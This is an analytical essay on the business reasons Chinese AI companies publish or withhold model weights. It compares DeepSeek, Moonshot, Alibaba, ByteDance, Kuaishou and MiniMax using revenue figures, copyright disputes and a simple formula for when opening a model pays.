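A company may publish weights because its leaders believe that such knowledge should be shared, as DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng has said for years. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a January 2025 Reuters report carried by Fidelity, quotes an interview in which he called open source "like a cultural practice, rather than a business practice". Liang also saw a benefit to the company, saying that open source gives it soft power.

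Publishing weights can also be a form of advertising, which is roughly the motive Ding had in mind. In some months of late 2024, Moonshot spent more than 100 million yuan promoting its Kimi app, according to 李 (2026), in *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*, but many of the people it attracted collected their reward points and never came back. Then DeepSeek released R1 and became famous with hardly any advertising, while Moonshot's k1.5, released the same day, went almost unnoticed. Moonshot soon changed its promotion plans, and that July it published K2's weights. This sequence suggests that R1 taught Moonshot the value of open weights, although 李 also attributes R1's success to its reasoning ability.

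Finally, a company that is behind may publish weights to weaken the leaders. Free models make it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to charge high prices, and Thorbecke thought Chinese releases had reduced the advantage American companies hoped to gain from their vast spending. Shao and Graylin placed more emphasis on the chip shortage, which led Chinese developers to let foreign cloud companies serve many of their users.

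All three motives lead to the same decision while a company is small, short of chips and behind, so telling them apart requires cases where they would lead to different decisions.

A company that publishes weights to get attention will publicise them. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a countdown page for Moonshot's K3 weights, invited visitors to press "Like" and had 230 people on its waiting list with less than two days to go. DeepSeek released the August version of V4-Pro, its flagship, with no obvious announcement. The companies' licences differ in the same way. Moonshot asks the most successful products to show Kimi's name and wants an agreement with large hosts, while anyone may sell DeepSeek's models under another name and pay nothing.

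DeepInfer is harder to explain as marketing, because most customers never see this kind of software and it helps rival hosts sell DeepSeek's models more cheaply. A DeepSeek engineer, Gao Xi, said that "the opponent is not other model developers but the passing time", according to Yicai's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of what people can do. An engineer's statement is weak evidence of a company's motives, but DeepSeek gave up enough by releasing DeepInfer to lend it some support. Moonshot's training tools are also slight evidence against a pure marketing explanation, though they may help it recruit researchers.

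If the tactic depends on a shortage of chips, companies with plenty of them should be less open, but this is only partly true. Liang reportedly told investors that Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its new chips to DeepSeek and more to bigger internet companies, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In April ByteDance and Alibaba were keeping their flagship language models closed, but Tencent published the weights of a new one, Hy3 preview, late that month. The three also differ from DeepSeek in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. A better test would be whether Moonshot keeps publishing its flagships once it can serve everyone who wants to subscribe.

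On this evidence, conviction best explains DeepSeek's choices, and it helped that its owner could afford them. Moonshot's choices look more like marketing and a challenger's tactic, so they are more likely to change when its circumstances do.

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has had the best model in the world, so neither has faced the most informative test, which is whether to give away a lead. A company that publishes only as a tactic would probably stop at that point, whereas Liang expects to keep DeepSeek's most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. DeepSeek's new safety conditions are strictest for models that match the best closed ones, so if DeepSeek catches up and then withholds the weights, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it did so for safety or to protect its lead.

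## Video models that were closed from the start

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was one of the best video generators in early 2026, and the company kept its weights private. In April, ChinaTalk cited it and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 in an article on Chinese AI companies going closed. But both companies had always sold these video generators only as services, so neither had changed its policy.

Showing that a company is becoming more closed requires comparing its newer releases with its older ones. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba let people download versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its Wan video models but offered 2.5 and later versions only as services. Seedance and Kling show no such change, since they appear to have been closed from the start.

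Counting these video models can make it look as if companies are moving away from open models. If ten developers each publish a language model and two other companies each start selling a closed video generator, the share of open models falls from 100% to 83%, even though nobody has withdrawn an open model.

China's wave of open releases in 2025 never covered some of the country's strongest products, including Seedance and Kling. Their developers may have kept them closed because something about video makes it unwise to publish weights, which may never be a concern for developers of language models. But if the reason was a strong position in the market, language model developers may have the same reason to stay closed as soon as they get ahead.

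### Seedance 2.0 and ByteDance's other models

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 with a blog post on 12 February 2026, according to Mann (2026), in *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*. A user describes a scene and can add up to nine images, three video clips and three sound clips as references. The model generates 4 to 15 seconds of video with matching speech, sound effects and music, and can cut between several camera shots in one clip. 黄 and 樊 (2026), in *Seedance宇宙，和它的裂痕*, write that scenes that took about ten attempts with earlier generators often came out right the first time.

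*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in The Batch, reports that paying users of CapCut, ByteDance's video-editing app, can use the model there, and businesses can use ByteDance's APIs or go through resellers. One reseller charged $0.30 per second of video, or $18 a minute. Atlas Cloud later listed it at $9.07 a minute. ByteDance has not disclosed the model's size, design or training data.

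ByteDance treats its language models much the same way. It keeps the main models behind its Doubao chatbot closed but publishes research models such as UI-TARS-1.5 and Seed-Coder. Alibaba's small Qwen models are lesser versions of its flagship, so outsiders can use them to get a sense of the paid product. ByteDance's published models are useful in their own right, but neither UI-TARS-1.5 nor Seed-Coder can generate video.

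### Kling's customers and revenue

Kuaishou sells Kling through subscriptions, credits for single clips, and contracts with businesses, according to the research company Sacra. Because Kuaishou is publicly listed, it tells investors how much Kling earns. In November 2025, the company expected Kling to earn about $140 million that year, more than twice its original target (Lv, 2025, *China's Kuaishou Says Kling AI Video Generator to Earn Over USD140 Million*).

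Kling's revenue then reached 650 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and more than 850 million (roughly $125 million) in the second. The second figure, from TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026), was over three times that of a year earlier. Growth may then have paused. Brokers expected about 850 million yuan again for the third quarter, according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*.

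### Do paying customers make video different?

Kling's customers include film and advertising producers, designers and game makers, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). Many also make short dramas, serials with very short episodes for phones. Seedance is even stronger in that business, where DoNews puts its reach at nearly 95%. In the first half of 2026 Seedance needed almost no selling and buyers had hardly any bargaining power, according to 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*. A company in that position would gain little from the publicity of offering its model as a free download, and doing so would let other companies host the model and compete for its customers.

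Language models also have paying customers, above all programmers, but Moonshot and Z.ai still released the weights of theirs. ByteDance differs from them because it can reach customers without releasing its models openly. Its video editing app, CapCut, reportedly has 736 million monthly users on phones, while Moonshot had to spend heavily on advertising before it turned to open weights.

ByteDance's closed chatbot models also suggest that the company's position matters more than the medium. Tencent's open releases in 2025 were mostly models for images, video and 3D, while its flagship language models were still closed in early April 2026. One would expect the opposite if video models were naturally harder to release openly than text models.

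### The cost of making video

Video is expensive to generate. OpenAI's video app Sora cost an estimated $1 million a day to run and had fewer than 500,000 daily users by the end, or more than $2 per user per day. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut the app down. Kuaishou planned capital spending of 26 billion yuan for 2026, up from about 11 billion, mainly on computing capacity for Kling and its other large models. The 2026 budget is more than seven times what Kling would earn in a year at its second-quarter rate.

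These costs are a good reason to charge for a service, but a developer can charge and still publish the weights, as DeepSeek does. High costs can even be a reason to publish, because third-party hosts then pay for some of the machines. That matters less to ByteDance, which plans capital spending of about 200 billion yuan a year, nearly eight times Kuaishou's.

Video models may differ from language models in size. MiniMax's video model H3 has 33 billion weights, just over 1% as many as Kimi K3. A film studio could run H3 on a single well-equipped machine, so a developer that releases the weights of a good video model risks losing customers who can run it themselves. Most of Moonshot's customers would still need to rent K3 from someone. Without knowing how large Seedance is, it is hard to say whether this worried ByteDance.

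### The film studios' dispute with ByteDance

The day after the launch, Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American films without permission "on a massive scale". People had shared clips of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and of film superheroes in new combinations. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' voices and faces, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

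Disney was the first to send ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. ByteDance replied that it would strengthen its safeguards but did not explain how, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the Motion Picture Association sent its own letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company.

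The letter argued that users were not to blame, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026). It said copying was built into the product because ByteDance had trained the model on the studios' films and released it without safeguards.

On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance signed an agreement on copyright safeguards for Seedance and the image generator Seedream, according to *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. Both sides promised to keep working on the safeguards. Six studios had also demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted material. The statements quoted in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) mention guardrails but include no promise about training.

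The agreement thus eased the conflict over Seedance's output but apparently did not resolve the one over training. ByteDance must face a separate lawsuit alleging that it used YouTube videos to train an older model, MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026).

Copyright is a better reason than cost for keeping weights private because, as MiniMax argued about H3, a developer can enforce safeguards only on a model it runs itself. A test of 15 image and video models by the start-up VN.ai gives this some support. Seedance 2.5 did noticeably better after the studios' letters, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*. H3 broke the test's rules on putting known characters in unsuitable scenes in 55% of the videos made from an image. But Midjourney, which is closed, had the worst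 results overall, so keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee effective safeguards.

Copyright is a less convincing explanation for ByteDance's decision to keep Seedance 2.0 closed, because the studios complained after it was already on sale as a closed service. ByteDance could have anticipated the complaints, since Disney and NBCUniversal had sued Midjourney in 2025. But if it had kept the model closed for fear of the studios, it would presumably have blocked their best-known characters before launch.

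### Deepfakes once the weights are public

In CapCut, ByteDance guards against deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings of real people) by blocking uploaded pictures that contain real faces. It also puts an invisible watermark in finished clips. The Batch found it unclear whether these safeguards also covered customers who reached the model through other companies. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without such checks, or train it further to produce content its developer would have blocked.

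One developer has already made an "uncensored" version of another video model, LTX 2.3. In MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!*, a discussion on H3's download page, he asked whether he could do the same with H3 and offer it on a website. He promised filters for illegal content, which he would provide instead of MiniMax.

Of the four reasons, this one is the most specific to video, because a video model can show a real person's face, while a language model can only imitate their writing. But it is a weak explanation of ByteDance's thinking in February, because the Cruise and Pitt clips came from the hosted service, which ByteDance fully controlled. The danger is still a sound argument against publishing Seedance's weights today.

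### MiniMax's H3

MiniMax announced H3 on 31 July, the day ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, and made the weights available in early August. It had run its earlier video generator, Hailuo, as a service for paying and trial users. H3 accepts the same numbers of reference images, video clips and sound clips as Seedance 2.0 and makes clips of the same length, with stereo sound. Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that sixteen chipmakers and developer communities, including Huawei's, announced support on the day of the release.

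Artificial Analysis ranks video models by having people choose between two clips without knowing which model made each one. MiniMax's H3 ranked first for editing video, second for generating it from text and third for generating it from an image, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*. It was the first open model to top one of these rankings.

Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* has a separate list for silent video made from an image, where H3 has 1,346 points, Seedance 2.0 has 1,337 and the next open model has 1,263. On the usual scale for such ratings, viewers would prefer H3 to Seedance 2.0 about 51 times in 100, and to the other open model about 62 times. H3 was therefore about as good as Seedance 2.0 and well ahead of any other model people could download. But ByteDance had just replaced Seedance 2.0, and customers still used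 Seedance for complicated work, as 黄 and 樊 report.

Like Alibaba with Qwen3.8-Max, MiniMax gave away a reduced version of what it sold. The download lacks the part that raises the picture to 2K resolution, so its output stops at 768 pixels on the shorter side. It also lacks H3-Context-IR, which turns a user's text and reference material into an organised plan for the model, so users have to prepare that input themselves using MiniMax's guides.

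黄 and 樊 also describe how MiniMax came to open H3. In mid-July, its sales staff asked several companies whether they would pay for an H3 API. They replied that a closed H3 could hardly compete with Seedance, which they already knew and which was built into many of the apps they used. MiniMax decided to publish the weights only after these replies. The account comes from one unnamed person, but it fits Atlas Cloud's price for H3 of $7.80 a minute, which is only 14% below Seedance 2.0 and would not persuade many studios to switch. Open Source For You's *MiniMax Releases H3 Multimodal AI Model To Challenge Seedance 2.5* (2026) instead puts H3's API price at a twelfth of Seedance 2.5's. Both comparisons can be right only if Seedance 2.5 costs over $90 a minute or, more likely, they use different settings.

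H3 is the clearest evidence against the argument from cost. By 27 August the hosting company fal.ai had adapted its published weights to make a five-second clip in less than three seconds. A developer used the faster version to build a website that streamed generated video continuously, and 37,000 people watched it on its first day. MiniMax got the improvement and the attention without doing that work itself.

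MiniMax's release of H3 also shows that a copyright dispute need not keep weights private. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had sued MiniMax over Hailuo, and by June a US court had refused to dismiss the case, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The court found it plausible that MiniMax had infringed the studios' rights both in training the model and in what it produced. MiniMax published H3 within about two months of that summary. The lawsuit and worries about likenesses influenced the licence's territorial limits but didn't stop MiniMax from publishing the model.

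Paying customers' preferences evidently mattered more. Customers preferred Seedance, so ByteDance could sell it without publishing anything, while MiniMax needed another way to get noticed. DeepSeek and Moonshot were in a similar position to MiniMax with their language models, which suggests that video and text differ less than the leading video companies' behaviour implies.

### Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0

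Neither ByteDance nor Kuaishou followed MiniMax. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 is closed, like its predecessor, and makes clips of up to 30 seconds, twice the previous limit. By mid-September ByteDance had begun cutting Seedance's prices. H3 may have contributed, but 钛媒体 links the cuts to a short-drama market that had stopped growing.

Kuaishou made Kling 4.0 generally available on 15 October. The model generates up to 30 seconds of video at a time and lets users specify how several individual frames should look. A cheaper version, Kling 4.0 Flash, is meant for short dramas and advertising, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Kuaishou opened the API to businesses and developers worldwide on 28 October and still makes money from API use and subscriptions. Two days later, Kling completed its $3 billion funding round, which left Kuaishou with about 68% of Kling.

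## The argument that open weights do not pay

Kuaishou earns money from Kling without publishing its weights, and in April 2026 many commentators expected developers of language models to close theirs to make money too. ChinaTalk gave this explanation: "Because teams training Chinese AI models need to make money." Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) makes a similar argument about the US, attributing the lead of closed models there partly to the economics.

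Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Chinese developers have far less capital than American ones, so they need revenue soon.
2. When a developer publishes weights, third-party hosts take revenue that would otherwise go to the developer.
3. A developer that closes its flagship gets this revenue back.
4. Customers keep using the model after it closes.

Thorbecke made a shorter version of the argument in the Taipei Times, writing that giving models away doesn't pay for training them. That is true, but a developer has to pay for training whether or not it publishes the weights, so the decision depends on whether the same model would earn more closed than open.

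### Capital in April and in December

According to ChinaTalk, American AI companies were attracting far more investment than Chinese ones. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese investor whose $20 million helped Alibaba get started, had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly 150 times their stake in Z.ai and MiniMax. Western venture capital was six times the size of China's and was going only to American developers. Z.ai and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong in January, and ChinaTalk saw the rush of Chinese AI companies to go public as another sign that money was short.

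In April Interconnects, the newsletter of the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert, also raised concerns, describing Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai as "precarious" in their ability to pay for rising training costs. It said that releasing the strongest models openly was in tension with putting the same resources into products that earn money.

The premise was right in April but weakened within months. DeepSeek raised roughly $23 billion in two rounds between June and November, more than all the Gulf money ChinaTalk had counted for Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai had a market value of $66 billion by September, although it had published the weights of one flagship model after another. Chinese start-ups still had much less money than the largest American developers, but investors were evidently willing to fund companies that gave their weights away.

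Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of the year, and that their models would show the effects three to nine months later. DeepSeek's second funding round counts against the prediction about fundraising, and it is too early to judge the one about models.

A shortage of capital does not explain which companies closed their models either. Alibaba had 474.5 billion yuan ($69.9 billion) in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, according to Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and buying equipment, was minus 44.7 billion yuan for the quarter. At that rate, its reserves would last about two and a half years. Alibaba had good reason to want more revenue,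 but it could afford an open flagship more easily than Moonshot, which published the weights of all its flagships in 2026.

### What hosts take and what developers keep

Hosts sell a great deal of access to open models. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) tracks three American start-ups that specialise in hosting them: Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. He finds near-exponential growth in the tokens they process. Fireworks announced in early November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone. That is more than 280 trillion a week, about four times what all models on OpenRouter processed in one week in August.

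These tokens come from American as well as Chinese models, and Lambert calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". The measurements also don't show the share of a model's total use that its developer serves, which is what this premise is about.

DeepSeek's accounts are more useful here, because anyone may host its models without paying it. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, cites figures from The Information for the first seven months of 2026. DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan, about ten times as much as in all of 2025, and a net loss of 715 million yuan. The gross margin of its API business was 82.9%, so about 83 yuan of every 100 in revenue remained after the direct costs of the service. The company-wide gross margin was 44.6%, presumably lower because DeepSeek also runs a free chatbot.

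If DeepSeek could have sold more API access at the same margin without raising its other costs, another 860 million yuan of API revenue would have covered the loss. Total revenue would then have been 2.8 times as high, a large but not absurd increase for a company whose sales had just grown tenfold. The loss supports the claim that open models had not yet paid for themselves, but the API margin is evidence against the claim that hosts leave the developer with almost nothing.

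DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which calls this the first rise in the list price of an open model. Other developers had already charged more for new versions of their models. Z.ai had done so with GLM-5.1, and a reader commented on ChinaTalk that Moonshot raised API prices by 58% in the week it published Kimi K2.6. The reader concluded that open weights had become marketing and that the profit came from the hosted service.

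Developers could raise prices partly because computing capacity was scarce. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, which relies mostly on unnamed investors and employees, reports that demand exceeded the supply of chips. Developers gave priority to customers who paid the full price or signed multi-year contracts.

A developer with no spare computing capacity doesn't lose a sale when a customer uses its open model through another host. It may lose one later, if the customer stays with that host after the developer adds capacity. Until then, releasing the weights costs it little. Moonshot was in this position in July, when it had to turn away new subscribers to K3.

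Moonshot also sought a share of the hosts' revenue. In August it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of what they earned from K3, according to a Reuters report that Nolan summarises. On $100 of a host's sales, Moonshot would get up to $30 without running any machines. If it made those sales itself at DeepSeek's API margin, it would keep about $83 in gross profit. A 30% share would therefore replace a little over a third of the gross profit on a sale lost to a host, and it would add profit on any sale that Moonshot had no capacity to make.

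In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), Florian Brand said that revenue-sharing licences were increasingly common and that Amazon had used one for its open model Ergo in December. Lambert replied that the developers would have to disclose whether the arrangement worked for them, since that would decide whether it lasts.

### Alibaba's prices and cloud results

Alibaba is the best test of whether closing a flagship model brings in revenue, because it changed course twice in 2026 and publishes quarterly results. Ding wrote in April that proprietary models let Alibaba charge more users directly, and that the company wanted AI income partly to offset weakness in e-commerce.

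The same report mentions price rises of up to 34%. Alibaba made these increases in March, before the three closed releases, and they applied to cloud and storage services, which customers also use when they run open models on Alibaba's rented machines. The increases show that Alibaba could charge its cloud customers more without closing a model.

Cloud revenue grew quickly after April, but its growth had already been accelerating. The figures in the table come from Alibaba Group's *Alibaba’s Investments in AI and Comprehensive Consumption Underpin Solid Q2 Results* (2025), Alibaba Group (2026), the June announcement and EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). Alibaba added its chip business to the cloud segment in the June quarter, so the earlier rates are not exactly comparable.

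| Quarter ending | Cloud growth on a year earlier | Weights of the largest current Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 34% | closed |
| March 2026 | 40% (external customers only) | Qwen3-Max closed, Qwen3.5-397B open from February |
| June 2026 | 45% | closed |
| September 2026 | 53% | open from 12 August |

Alibaba's revenue from AI-related products grew fastest in the quarter in which it made its flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, free to download. Revenue rose 45%, from 12.4 billion yuan in the June quarter to 17.9 billion in the September quarter, the latter figure according to 程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*. The model was available for a little over half of the September quarter. The cloud business's margin also rose, from 12% to 14.5%.

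The results make it hard to argue that Alibaba had to keep its flagship closed for its AI business to grow, but they don't prove that the open flagship helped. Customers may have signed their contracts before August, and the figure for AI products doesn't separate payments for Qwen models from rent for the machines that run them.

Alibaba's AI Labs and Applications segment, which includes Qwen's developers, the Qwen app and the office assistant QwenWork, was in a much worse position than the cloud business. In the June quarter it had revenue of 3.3 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 13.9 billion, up from a loss of 3.2 billion a year earlier. The loss was about two and a half times the cloud segment's profit. In the September quarter revenue rose to 4.4 billion yuan, 凤凰网 reports, but the loss was again larger than a year earlier, according to SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby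 o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026).

People inside Alibaba could use these accounts to argue for either open or closed models. The unit's loss is a reason to charge for everything it makes, but the company as a whole might accept that loss because popular models bring customers to its cloud.

Closing models may also earn less than its supporters expect. The economist Frank Nagle, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, estimated that users would have to spend $350 million to $1.23 billion more on running language models if all open models disappeared. By comparison, Alibaba spent almost $10 billion on equipment and other capital goods in the June quarter. Nagle's figure would be larger now because people use open models far more than when he made the estimate, but it covered every open model in the world, and Alibaba could have captured only part of it.

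### Whether customers would stay

Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. Commentators often cite Qwen's total as evidence of its hold on users. The total shows how widely Qwen has spread but is little evidence of who would pay for it, because a download costs nothing and one company's software may fetch the same model many times.

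Alibaba looks weaker when measured by paid use. Chinese models processed 34 of the 69 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 3 August, the same article reports. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models in another weekly ranking from around that time were Chinese. It names seven companies behind them, and Alibaba is not among them. This suggests that Alibaba had turned few of its many users into customers who pay by the token. Qwen could still have been popular, because many people run small Qwen models on their own machines, where OpenRouter cannot count them.

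Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, points out that OpenRouter's customers also switch easily. According to Mozilla, Google's models received the most requests there for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook them in August. If Alibaba closes a model, it has to win such customers again with each release, and so do its competitors.

Estimates of closed models' share of usage differ widely. Closed models account for about 80% of usage and cost six times as much as open ones on average, according to Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* But Tunguz found that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of classifiable tokens on OpenRouter. OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, so its figure is probably too high for the market as a whole.

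American companies still mostly buy from the two leading closed developers. Nolan cites data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending on AI. In July, 43.5% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, while 6.1% of those that spent money on AI used platforms for open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. These figures support the premise for Anthropic and OpenAI, but they don't show that customers would be as loyal to a somewhat weaker closed Chinese model. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, argued that businesses would not pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough. That is a reason to choose a Chinese model only while it stays cheap.

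ChinaTalk itself conceded that an open model makes it easier to attract attention "than a closed one no-one wants to pay for".

Some users would leave if Alibaba stopped releasing weights, because they want a model of their own. Thomson Reuters built its in-house model, Thomson-1, on an open Qwen model that it had adapted. Thomson-1 now does document reviews that the company previously ran on Claude. Anthropic thus lost work to Alibaba's open weights, though Alibaba may not earn anything from it. If Alibaba had kept that Qwen model closed, Thomson Reuters would probably have started from another company's open model instead of becoming a customer of Alibaba's API.

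Other users of open models would happily let someone else run them. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning regular use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure. An AI company can sell these users a hosted service whether or not it publishes the weights, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot all sell one.

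### When opening a model pays

Whether opening pays depends on three quantities:

- the share kept, which is the part of an open model's total use that its developer serves itself;
- the margin ratio, which is the developer's profit per token with open weights divided by its profit per token with closed weights;
- the usage ratio, which is the model's total use with open weights, including use at hosts, divided by its use with closed weights.

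With a closed model, the developer earns its margin on all usage. With an open one, it earns a possibly lower margin on the share it keeps of a possibly larger total. Training costs the same in both cases and drops out of the comparison. Opening therefore pays if

share kept × margin ratio × usage ratio > 1.

If a developer releases a model's weights, keeps 40% of the usage, and earns 60% of the closed margin on it, the developer earns 24% (0.4 × 0.6) of what the closed model would have earned from the same total usage. The open model therefore needs about 4.2 times as much total usage to earn the same amount. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative, since no developer has published its real ones.

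| Share kept | Margin ratio | Usage ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 10 |

Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the result. ChinaTalk in effect assumes a case near the bottom of the table. DeepSeek's API margin suggests that at least one open developer was nearer the top, although it doesn't show how much DeepSeek would have earned with closed models.

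Payments from hosts make opening more attractive. If hosts in the 40% example pass on a fifth of the closed margin for each token they serve, the developer earns 0.24 from its own service and 0.12 from theirs. It then needs only 2.8 times the usage to match the closed profit. A developer with its own cloud also earns money when people rent computers there to run the model. Alibaba had 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025, according to a report by the research firm Omdia that Alibaba cites, so it could expect to earn something from a large share of the Chinese companies that run Qwen in the cloud. Moonshot has no comparable cloud business and depends on agreements with companies that do.

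A shortage of machines also changes the calculation. Suppose a developer can serve only 100 customers and would fill all its places with or without open weights. If opening the weights raises the model's total customers to 250, the developer's share falls to 40%, but it still serves 100. It is worse off only if it has to lower its price, and anything the hosts pay it is extra income.

The formula leaves out some longer-term effects. Interconnects argues that developers increasingly improve their models by observing how people use them for real work, which favours closed models because a developer learns much less from customers who use its model through another company's hosting service. In favour of open models, Lambert (2026) points out in *How open model ecosystems compound* that most of the computing for a leading model goes into research before the final training run, and that Chinese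 developers may each save on research because the others publish so much.

The saving on research is a good reason for China to want open developers, but a weaker reason for any one company to be open. Alibaba can learn from Moonshot's technical reports whether or not it publishes Qwen4-Max. A company that closes its best model while its rivals stay open still gets most of the benefit and gives up less, at least until its rivals close theirs too.

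### Open rivals and the price of a closed model

AI Proem's sources thought that China's developers could not all stay closed for long. If every developer charged for its best model, each could earn a good margin. But a developer that was behind could undercut the others by publishing a similar model, and it would lose little by doing so. As long as one strong open model remains, the owners of closed models can't charge much more than the open one costs to use.

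The newsletter presents this as game theory, saying that two developers would both stay closed but a third would open its models. The weaker of two developers could have the same motive, however, so a third isn't essential. Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one is behind, has other income, or believes in openness. In 2026, China had developers of all three kinds.

Qwen4-Max seems to be an example of this limit on prices. Alibaba released it as a closed model but charged less for it than for its open predecessor. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) reports that the price of cached input, which the service has stored from earlier requests, fell by 70%, far more than the price of ordinary input. This cut matters most to programmers, because coding tools send the same files repeatedly. AI Proem's sources said that cached input made up most of what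 these customers paid for.

If 90% of the input is cached, a million input tokens cost about 43 cents on Qwen3.8-Max and about 22 cents on Qwen4-Max. The 90% is an assumption, but Qwen4-Max is cheaper whatever the share. Alibaba also charged $4.50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of the open Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stan reports that in Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. With those results, Alibaba could hardly have charged more than Moonshot for programming.

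Lower prices need not mean lower profits, though. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion weights for each token, down from 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max, so it is probably cheaper to run. Alibaba may have passed on only part of the saving. Because the weights are closed, no other company can host the model at a lower price and force Alibaba to pass on the rest.

### Lin Junyang's departure and competition with ByteDance

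AI Proem reports that Lin Junyang, who had led the Qwen team, left after clashing with Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Lin believed in open models, while Wu wanted to make more money from AI. The account is second-hand, and the dates of Alibaba's open and closed releases only partly fit it. If accurate, it is consistent with the revenue argument, because it describes how those who wanted revenue got their way.

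Competition with ByteDance is another possible motive. ByteDance built the popular chatbot Doubao with closed models, which may have suggested to Alibaba that a Chinese company didn't need open weights to win users at home. ByteDance's cloud business also sells coding subscriptions that run on other companies' open models. If Alibaba releases the weights of its flagship model, it risks supplying a rival in the cloud market, which Alibaba leads.

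This is the concern about hosts again, applied to one especially large host. It would explain why Alibaba wanted control over who sells its best model, but not why it needed to close the model completely, because the licence for Qwen3.8-Max already required large sellers of access to get permission. Both motives may have played a part, but there is less evidence for them than for Alibaba's openly stated wish to earn more from AI.

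The weakness in e-commerce that Ding mentioned explains Alibaba's later decisions less well. Alibaba's revenue from merchants' advertising and fees fell by 7% in the June quarter, and in August the company released its flagship model with open weights. E-commerce profit rose by 243% from a low base in the September quarter, and in November Alibaba kept its next flagship closed. If poor e-commerce revenue had driven the policy, one would expect Alibaba to have closed the August model and opened the November one.

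### The August opening and the November closing

Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max weeks after Kimi K3 came out, and K3 had raised two of the formula's three terms. It raised the margin ratio by reducing what Alibaba could charge for a closed model of similar quality. It also raised the usage ratio, because customers had an alternative and a closed Qwen would have had fewer users. Opening could therefore pay in August even if it had not in April.

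While setting out its plans to make more money from AI in its June quarter results, Alibaba proudly told shareholders that it had opened the flagship's weights. It probably didn't regard open weights as lost revenue.

The claim that open flagships don't pay is therefore too strong, as is the claim that they always do. Alibaba decided model by model, and in August it evidently expected more from an open flagship than from a closed one. A strong open rival can make opening a model worthwhile, but Alibaba still kept Qwen4-Max closed in November despite competition from K3.1 Pro.

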